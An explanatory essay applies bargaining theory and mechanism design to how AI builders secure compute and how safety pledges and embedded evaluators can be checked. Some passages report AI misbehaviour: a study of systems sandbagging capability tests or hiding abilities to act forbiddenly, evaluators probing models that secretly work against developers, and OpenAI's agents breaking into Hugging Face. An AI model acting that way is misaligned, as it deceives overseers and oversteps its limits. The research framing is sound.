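Several rounds of offers, or an auction, might do better still. There are too many possible procedures to check one by one, but the *revelation principle* makes this unnecessary. Under this principle, people can achieve any equilibrium outcome of any bargaining procedure by honestly reporting their private information to a coordinator who applies a fixed rule, and honest reporting is itself an equilibrium.

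Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why the parties have no reason to lie to the coordinator. The coordinator asks each party for its true valuation in confidence, then does on its behalf what a party with that valuation would have done in the original procedure. A party would gain from lying only if it would also have gained from acting differently in the original procedure, and in equilibrium no party would.

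In the example, the coordinator would promise to buy everything for 45 if the holder says it is cheap, or half for 30 if it says it is dear, and then ask which it is. To find the limit of what any rules can do, a designer therefore needs to examine only rules under which participants do best by answering honestly. Under the principle, the coordinator must still pay the cheap holder its extra 15 to get an honest answer.

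### When both sides have something to hide

With the two-type holder, the rule of paying 60 always produced a deal, but the builders avoided it because they preferred a larger share. When both groups have private information, there may be no rule that always produces a deal.

Let *v* be what the compute is worth to the builders and *c* what it costs the holder to supply it. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume the following:

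- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single thing that they can't divide.
- Each knows its own figure but not the other's. The two figures are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The two ranges overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether a deal makes sense.
- Neither party minds risk, and each simply adds money to the value of the object.
- Each takes part only if it expects to gain, given what it knows about itself.
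- Nobody else puts in money.

They proved that no procedure can then guarantee a deal exactly when *v* is greater than *c*, and that some worthwhile deals will fail under any rules.

Suppose *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. To keep the two groups honest, the rules must leave each of them an information rent. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula implies that on a deal with a gap *d* = *v* − *c*, these rents add up to 1 − *d* on average, while the deal creates a gain of *d*. The gains can therefore cover the rents only if *d* averages at least 1/2 across the deals that happen. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average would be 1/3, which is too little to cover the rents.

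Giving up the deals with the smallest gaps raises the average while losing the least value. If the groups trade only when the gap is at least *k*, the average gap is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *k* = 1/4. So under the best feasible rules, a deal happens only when the compute's value to the builders exceeds its cost to the holder by at least 1/4 on this scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | When a deal happens | Probability | Average joint gain |
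|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, if nobody hid anything | *v* > *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Best feasible | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Middleman who maximises profit | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The best rules lose almost 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but only about 16 per cent of the gains, because the lost deals are small.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, neither side is honest. The seller (the holder) names (2/3)*c* + 1/4, and the buyer (the builders) names (2/3)*v* + 1/12. If *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.7, the holder asks for about 0.58 and the builders offer 0.55, so the deal fails, although both would have gained from a price of 0.6.

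A fixed price achieves eight-ninths of the best feasible gain, and neither side has a reason to bluff because neither can affect the price. Builders and a holder who would otherwise spend months bluffing might prefer a fixed price.

Which group starts with the compute also matters. McKelvey and Page (2000) extend the theorem in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*. In the uniform case they study, the most efficient rules always favour leaving things as they are. Builders who already hold a lease are therefore more likely to end up with the compute than builders who have to ask for one.

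### Outside money and other ways round the theorem

Suppose an outside funder charges the builders the holder's stated cost and pays the holder the builders' stated value. Neither group can gain by lying, because its own figure affects whether the deal happens but not what it pays or receives. Every worthwhile deal therefore goes ahead. However, the funder loses *v* − *c* on each deal, which averages 1/6 per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that every efficient scheme needs at least this large a subsidy.

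The subsidy is expensive, since the funder spends about 0.167 to raise the joint gain by about 0.026, and the rest becomes extra profit for the two groups. It makes sense only for a funder who values the project for other reasons, such as a government that wants a safety tool to exist. Both groups would also have to trust the funder to pay.

The two sides could avoid the subsidy by agreeing earlier. If neither yet knows its own figure, each expects to gain 1/6 from the funder's scheme, so each would pay 1/12 in advance, and together these payments would cover the funder's expected loss. A holder that already knew its costs were high would refuse to pay because it would expect no deal. Builders should therefore try to settle the pricing rules well before either side knows how scarce compute will be.

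The choice of middleman also affects how often deals happen. A broker who maximizes his own profit allows a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2. Deals then happen an eighth of the time, less than half as often as under the best rules.

The theorem also depends on its assumptions. If everyone knows that the compute is worth at least 80 to the builders and costs at most 60, a fixed price of 70 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception with only a few possible values. If the seller's figure is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that people simply add money to the value of the object, and finds that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. It also cites many papers showing that the inefficiency disappears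 as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This probably helps builders who rent ordinary chips more than those who need one of the few very large clusters.

### A holder that could supply a rival

So far, refusing a deal left the builders with their smaller project, worth 20. A holder may be able to leave them worse off if they refuse, by supplying a competitor.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but both feared that another country would buy them. Ukraine agreed to become a non-nuclear state and began dismantling its arsenal, and it was paid without selling the missiles to anyone. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards the dismantling, and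 Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

In a model by Jehiel and colleagues, a seller has one object and several possible buyers. Each buyer has a value for the object and suffers a loss if a particular other buyer gets it. The seller announces its rules, and the buyers then decide whether to take part. The seller can't charge a buyer who stays out, but it can decide who gets the object in that case, so a buyer's outside option depends on the seller's rules. In this model, the seller can collect money from buyers who receive nothing, and if the losses are much larger than the values, it does best to take the payments and sell to nobody.

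To apply this to compute, suppose the holder can earn 30 from ordinary customers or 40 from a rival of the builders. The builders have found another cluster, but they would lose 15 if the rival got this one. The holder can ask them for 15 to turn the rival away, sell to ordinary customers, and finish with 45. If a second developer would also lose 15, the holder can tell each of them that the rival gets the compute unless both pay, and finish with 60.

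If the builders do need the cluster, the rival weakens their bargaining position. Suppose their smaller project would be worth only 5 if the rival had the compute. The outside options are then 5 and 40, the surplus is 55, and splitting the surplus equally leaves the builders with 32.5 instead of the earlier 45.

Builders who say publicly that a rival's system would be a disaster also reveal to the resource holder how much they would pay to prevent it. The holder can then charge them more if they are more worried about careless competitors.

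The threat may be weaker in practice than in the model, for two reasons. First, the model assumes the seller can commit to anything. If the rival would pay only 25, the holder would earn 5 less by supplying it than by supplying its ordinary customers, so the builders might reasonably doubt the threat. Second, the model assumes a single sale to one buyer. Ukraine couldn't easily rebuild a missile it had taken apart, but a holder that turns a rival away in March can supply it in April. Builders who pay for exclusivity should therefore pay month by month, and should first ask a lawyer whether the arrangement breaks competition law.

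Jehiel and colleagues find that when only the buyers know how much they value an object and how much harm they would do to others, the seller's most profitable rules can be inefficient. The seller sometimes keeps an object it should sell and sometimes sells one it should keep.

### Should the careful developer get cheaper compute?

A holder, or a government that can influence prices, might want to help the developer it considers most careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how that help affects safety.

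Developers race to build an AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$):

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here *p* is the level of performance and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 per cent chance. The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

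When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if *θ* > *α*/*β*, because multiplying both uses of compute by *m* multiplies *s* by $m^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is *θ* = 1. If *θ* = 2, quadrupling compute while dividing it the same way halves *s*, which lowers an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to 67 per cent. If *θ* = 0.5, the same increase raises the chance from 80 to 85 per cent. So people who disagree about whether cheap compute is dangerous may actually disagree about whether safety research can keep up with performance as both grow.

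A discount for one developer has less obvious effects. If a somewhat more careful developer gets its compute at half price, its competitor falls further behind and cuts back on safety to keep up. The careful developer spends more on safety, but this may not make up for the risk its competitor adds. If the careless developer gets the discount instead, its lead lets it slow down, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that giving the careless developer the discount is often safer when "careful" means expecting greater losses from a disaster.

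They also consider developers who are careful in the sense that they believe safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the careful developer's competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, then helping the careful developer is better. If the two disagree only a little, helping the careful developer can be worse. But a discount large enough to make compute almost free lets a developer win easily and still spend heavily on safety, so the probability of a good outcome approaches 1. This assumes that the prize is fixed, because a developer that always gains from more performance might not slow down.

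These findings are patterns that appeared when the model was solved numerically for many combinations of parameters, and they have not been proved in general. They also assume that developers value safety only because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. If the builders are like that, the argument against helping them is much weaker.

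In this model, the holder can see exactly how careful each developer is. In reality, every developer who wants a discount will claim to be careful. The discount's effect may also depend on whether a developer is somewhat or extremely careful, which is hard to tell from outside. Tying the discount to a stated amount of safety work seems safer than tying it to a developer's reputation. Jensen and colleagues suggest further research on contracts of this kind.

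### Skills that a group can hide but not fake

A skill is harder to exaggerate than a cost when the other side can ask for a demonstration. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry for AI systems whose abilities and preferences are both unknown. A capable system can deliberately do badly on a test (*sandbagging*), but a weak system can't do well on a test that is beyond it.

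A version of the revelation principle holds in this setting. Because the agent acts after it reports, the rules have to make it both honest and obedient. They must also deter combinations of lying and disobeying, such as a system that pretends to be weak and then uses its hidden ability to do something forbidden.

In the main example of sandbagging, the designer tests an AI and then decides which actions to permit. Whether testing helps depends on how the AI's ability is related to its preferences.

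- *If the more capable systems share more of the designer's aims*, testing works perfectly. The designer gives more freedom to systems that do well. Good systems have no reason to hide their ability, and bad ones can't fake it. The designer does as well as if she had known everything from the start.
- *If the more capable systems share fewer of the designer's aims*, testing is useless. The designer would like to restrict the systems that do well, so they do badly on purpose. She can do no better than to set one list of permitted actions for all of them.

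Groups can often understate what they have but not overstate it. A holder can hide spare chips, but it can't run a trial job on 20,000 chips if it has only 10,000. Builders can make a model look weaker than it is but not stronger, at least if the holder supervises the test. Both sides should therefore avoid punishing good results. A government that imposes stricter rules on any laboratory whose model passes a certain score gives laboratories a reason to score just below it. Sourbut and colleagues showed that ability and aims can vary independently, so a group that proves its ability may still have bad aims.

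Other results carry over badly because they assume that rewards are free. A reward in training is only a number, so a developer can give an AI a million as easily as one. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with unlimited free rewards, a designer can get any outcome she wants from several agents by scoring what they report about each other, as long as different types of agent hold different beliefs about the others. Builders could ask two cloud companies to report on each other's spare capacity, but they would have to pay real money, and the companies might collude on what to report. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to later work, and the desired outcome is only one of the mechanism's equilibria.

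Unlike the AI systems in the model, a company can also refuse to take part, so anyone applying these results to a resource holder has to add the participation constraint that made the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem hard.

### Safety spending when nothing is hidden

Too little safety work can result even when each side knows the other's costs, as in the supply chain studied in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). There, a provider (the resource holder) owns a language model, and several competing firms (the builders) pay for access to it.

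The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over its access fee. Each firm then decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own use, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider, which benefits from safety only because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

The provider may therefore spend too little. It pays for the work before bargaining starts and gets back only part of its value, much like the builders who spent 30 on software before agreeing a price. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and that effective safety grows with the square root of the data it collects. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, as long as the firms also do safety work, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the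 industry.

If the firms are doing safety work of their own, they make up for the provider's underspending, so the final product is just as safe but costs more to make safe. If they are doing none, the underspending makes the product less safe. The firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others.

The provider spends at least as much on safety under a flat subscription as under a per-use fee, because a subscription doesn't discourage use and so leaves more profit to bargain over. Builders negotiating for access to an AI model could ask for a subscription partly for this reason. A minimum safety standard also raises safety spending in the economic model, although a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

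Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce such standards perfectly, that the firms are alike, and that access to the model doesn't let one firm destroy the others. He also excludes catastrophic risks. His analysis covers errors such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice, where more training data steadily reduces the number of accidents. We can learn little from it about a rare disaster that harms people outside the market.

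### A licence that depends on stakeholders' consent

The people outside the market might want a say themselves. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving them one by making an AI agent's compute depend on their support.

People affected by the agent receive a currency, separate from the compute, which they can spend in each period to support the agent or to stop it. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours many small contributors over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36. The supporters give 20 units in total, but their strength is (5 × √4)² = 100, against 36 for the opponent, so the agent runs.

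The agent gets compute if its support passes a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. The margin for starting can be higher than the margin for continuing, so that small changes of opinion don't switch the agent on and off. More net support releases more compute, up to a safety ceiling that contributors can't raise. This ceiling resembles the safety floor that the builders keep out of bargaining. The decision is recorded in a signed digital licence, and the chips stop working for the agent when the licence expires or its budget runs out.

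The square-root rule relies on checking identities. If the opponent could split the 36 among nine false accounts, the opposition's strength would rise to (9 × 2)² = 324 and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. Their main theorem, that the decision follows the breadth and intensity of support, also assumes that everyone's valuations are common knowledge, so it doesn't solve the problem of private information that the earlier models addressed.

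Chandra and colleagues say their proposal suits agents with a definite community, reversible effects and results that somebody can verify, such as an agent that allocates electricity in a town. They exclude catastrophic harm from its scope. They consider it an open problem that a capable agent might persuade the people who vote on its compute.

They also don't expect a commercial developer to adopt the scheme simply because it is good. Either a regulator would require it, or the developer would be a cooperative whose members want it, or a laboratory would use a reduced version internally. To make the scheme more attractive, they would limit a developer's liability for harm to a deposit paid in advance, as long as the agent stayed within its licence.

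### Who enforces the rules, and what money can't buy

Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority, so if the resource holder keeps that key, the vote is only advisory. The other models have the same weakness, though their papers discuss it less. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume a coordinator that applies the rule whatever the parties report, and Jehiel and colleagues assume sellers who do exactly what they announced. But a holder that owns the chips can ignore a rule once it dislikes the result.

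The holder can also misuse what it learns. If it sees the builders' truthful report that the compute is worth 80 to them, it can abandon the agreed formula and ask for 79. An auditor like the one suggested in the first section would prevent this by publishing only the decision and the price. But someone, such as a court, a regulator or a bank holding a large deposit, must still be able to make the holder deliver at that price.

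Payments also work only on aims that the holder is willing to trade for money. Suppose the holder could earn 30 from other customers and would give up 25 to see the project fail. Helping then costs it 55, which the builders can still cover with an offer of 60. If it would give up 60 to see the project fail, helping costs it 90, which is more than the builders can afford. A ministry that thinks the project is wrong may refuse any payment. If the builders become known for paying objectors, holders with no objection will invent one.

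A hostile holder may also accept too easily. Suppose a supplier that could earn 30 elsewhere expects to gain 25 by copying the builders' model. It can offer its compute for 5 and underbid honest competitors. It would choose the same package from the menu at the start of this section as a holder with low costs, because the choice shows how much a holder wants the deal but not why. Builders who receive an unusually low offer should use evidence of the supplier's past behavior to find out what else it hopes to gain.

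## Checking that promises are kept

Either group can secretly break its promises. The builders may work less carefully than they promised, and the holder may use some of the promised compute for its own purposes. In the first section's example, a share of at least 30 per cent in the finished project gave the holder enough reason to deliver the compute. A separate calculation is needed to work out how to get careful work from the builders.

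### The price of careful work

Suppose the holder is a funder that pays the builders' ordinary costs and can see only whether the project succeeds. Careful work costs the builders 10 more than careless work and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The holder offers a bonus *b* for success. Careful builders expect to earn 0.9*b* − 10 and careless builders expect to earn 0.6*b*, so care pays only if 0.3*b* ≥ 10, which requires a bonus of at least 33.3.

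The holder then expects to pay 0.9 × 33.3 = 30 for care that costs the builders 10. The other 20 is rent. The builders could have collected 0.6 × 33.3 = 20 on average without taking any care, so the holder has to leave them at least that much after the cost of care.

This rent can lead the holder to give up on care even when care is worth more than it costs. If success is worth 60 to the holder, care adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 at a cost of 10. But the holder would have to pay 30 to get it, so it will prefer careless work with no bonus. It will offer the bonus only if success is worth more than 100 to it. The rent would disappear if the builders could pay 20 in advance or accept a penalty for failure, but many builders don't have the money.

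Checking the work also reduces the rent. Suppose an inspector catches careless work half the time, and builders who are caught lose the bonus. Careless builders now expect to receive only 0.3*b*, so a bonus of 16.7 is enough. The holder expects to pay 15, and the rent falls from 20 to 5. The holder should be willing to spend up to 15 on the inspection. The inspection is worth less if the inspector also faults careful work. If this happens one time in five, the bonus has to rise to 23.8.

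### Work that nobody measures

The bonus also requires a good way to measure success, because a system can pass its launch tests and still have a dangerous flaw that nobody finds for a year.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model an agent divides its effort between several tasks, and the principal can pay only for results that it can measure. If it can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

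$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,(C_{12}/C_{22})}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The *C* terms describe how the agent's cost of effort changes, and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the agent takes away from task 2 when putting one more unit into task 1. The rate is lower when the agent dislikes risk (*r*) or the measurement is noisy (*σ*²), because both increase the denominator.

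The main result is that the holder should pay no bonus for releases when the numerator is negative. Suppose an extra hour spent on releases is worth 2 to the holder, an extra hour of safety testing is worth 3, and each extra hour on releases takes 0.8 hours away from testing. The numerator is then 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. A bonus would lead to more releases, but for each extra hour spent on them, the holder would gain 2 and lose testing worth 2.4. Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to schools, where paying teachers for test scores can draw effort away from whatever the tests leave out.

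This argument for a flat fee assumes that the agent will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. That is a fair assumption about builders who care about safety, but builders who do only what they are paid for would give the holder neither releases nor testing under a flat fee.

Customers can create the same incentive without anyone designing it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it must keep releasing them to stay competitive. It also said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. The draft gave no figure for that spending. Anthropic has no measure of accidents avoided that is comparable to its daily revenue.

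Holmström and Milgrom point out that a principal can also encourage a task by making competing tasks less attractive. A resource holder could set aside compute that nobody may use for releases. The safety team would then not have to compete with the product teams for it, but would need a way to check that the holder had provided it.

### When control lowers effort

Checks may also offend the people being checked. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with a game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent received 120 points and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who got two points for each one transferred. The principal could either set no minimum transfer or require at least 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents chose a transfer for each case before they learned the principal's choice.

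A selfish agent would transfer nothing when free, so even a low minimum should help the principal. The approximate average transfers were:

| Minimum available to the principal | Agent left free | Principal imposes the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 |

The minimum of 5 cut the average transfer by about half, because it forced little out of selfish agents and annoyed the generous ones. The minimum of 20 barely lowered the average. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 themselves, agents transferred far more than when the principal had chosen it.

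Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the versions with low and medium minimums, with 364 subjects. The hidden costs were mostly small, and the results largely conflict with the original ones.

The game also contains no inspections, since a minimum limits what the agent can do but doesn't show what it did. Two other experiments are closer to monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied a telephone fund-raising company that paid its callers partly for the pledges they claimed to have won. When the company appeared to be catching fewer false claims, a substantial share of the callers made more of them, though many did not. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (2008), David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval had people do a real task. Monitoring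 generally raised effort, but they found some evidence that monitoring above a certain intensity lowered it when the principal and agent had a personal connection and the principal profited from the work.

So monitoring is most likely to lower effort when one partner personally chooses to monitor the other, the monitoring catches little, and the other partner would have worked well anyway. It is more likely to raise effort when many people would otherwise cheat, or when the same rule applies to everyone. Builders and a holder can probably avoid most of the offence by writing the checks into the first contract, applying them to both sides, and having a third party carry them out. If the builders wait until after a bad month to ask for the holder's logs, the request will look like an accusation.

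### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was in the builders' position, and OpenAI's leadership was the resource holder.

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused.

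Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

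OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work, but didn't say how much compute the team had received. That summer Altman reaffirmed the pledge of at least 20 per cent for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI told American senators in a letter that it had meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for one team.

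Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who have lost a fight over a budget may not describe it fairly. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name. The team probably received far less than it had expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague.

One of the sources said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team would have had 20,000 chips each year if it got 20 per cent every year, but only 5,000 each year if it got 5 per cent a year for four years. The source also said the team might have got 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under that schedule, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request until the middle of 2026 and still kept its promise.

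The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total supply later grew tenfold, a fifth of the old amount would have been 2 per cent of the new one. If safety work anywhere in the company counted, OpenAI could have included product testing it needed to do anyway.

### Anthropic's 6 and 12 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and how Anthropic had divided its compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives the week as 13 to 20 July.

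Neither percentage is comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent. Anthropic divided safety compute by research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, whereas OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. The 6 and 12 per cent also can't be added to make 18. If the AI-led work is part of the research total, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6 per cent.

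Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole effort on safety. Both points are reasonable. As an example of the second, a researcher can spend a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception and use very few chips.

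The figures still depend on Anthropic's judgement, because Anthropic chose the week, decided which projects counted as safety, and did the arithmetic. The safety share would be lower in a week when a large training run started than in a week when one had just finished. An outsider can check whether the definitions make sense, but not whether a particular job belonged under safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much compute each large developer uses for research and for running its models. Outsiders could use such estimates to spot a wildly false total, but not to find out how a company divides its research compute between safety and capability.

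Publishing the numbers was still useful, because if the share falls, people can now ask Anthropic why. It would be more useful if Anthropic repeated the measurement with the same definitions in weeks that someone else picked at random.

### Writing a pledge that someone can check

A resource pledge needs a fixed quantity, a date, a log, and an auditor whom the resource holder does not choose. For example, OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team at least 2.2 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips in every quarter until June 2027, which is about what 1,000 chips provide if they run all the time. An outside auditor would count the hours in the cluster's records after each quarter.

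Stating the promise in chip-hours avoids arguments over what total a percentage applies to, and a quarterly deadline stops the resource holder from postponing everything to the last year. However, a fixed amount becomes less valuable to a team whose needs grow with the company. The two sides could instead agree on a fixed minimum plus a share of new capacity, with the share applying only to chips the auditor can count.

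*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a log might work. Its purpose is to verify that AI companies are slowing down their capability research, but a safety team could use the same records. A company would log every job's owner, chip type, running time, code and data, and link the job to any others it started. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

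In a made-up example of a disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 4 per cent to other research, and 4 per cent to classifiers that watch for misuse. If the company counts only the other research as safety research, the safety share of research compute is 4/68, or about 6 per cent. If it also counts the classifiers, the share is 8/72, or about 11 per cent. So two honest companies that divide their compute identically could publish figures that differ by almost a factor of two.

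Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe about 30 of their non-capability projects, sampled at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really went to capability work, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be mislabelled is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance falls to 45 per cent. An auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelled project, which may be hard because the company writes the description.

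They warn that the basic scheme isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, which could run work on outside compute that never enters the log or label capability research as something else. They think further measures could keep the error around 6 per cent even under strong pressure. That is accurate enough to check whether a company has cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, as in their example of a slowdown. But if they mean 6 per cent of all compute, an error that size could hide the entire safety budget in the earlier disclosure.

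A single safety team has an easier problem, because it knows which jobs it ran. It can compare its own records with the holder's and ask the auditor to settle any difference, so the remaining question is who the auditor should be.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

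The terms under negotiation were less generous at first. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the talks said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

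Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had moved in. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
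|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
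| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Its team has company computers, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the question is important enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*.

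METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This helps readers because METR's conclusions may rely on evidence they can't see. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), METR lists the non-public evidence it had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, and tries to mark where its conclusions rely on such evidence.

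Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish in full, so evaluators are the obvious people to check the 6 per cent. Anthropic plans to have them monitor its published metrics, and a METR report on how Anthropic sorted its July jobs would be a good early test of the arrangement.

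#### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

OpenAI's evaluators also get real access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. But each team has a narrow task. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and OpenAI admits that METR had proposed examining more. Apollo has six people working for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks.

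OpenAI can in many cases approve the teams' members and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support part of its account. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

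Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A team in Superalignment's position would get little help from the agreements, since nobody has the job of checking whether the promised compute was delivered.

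Evaluators also need enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

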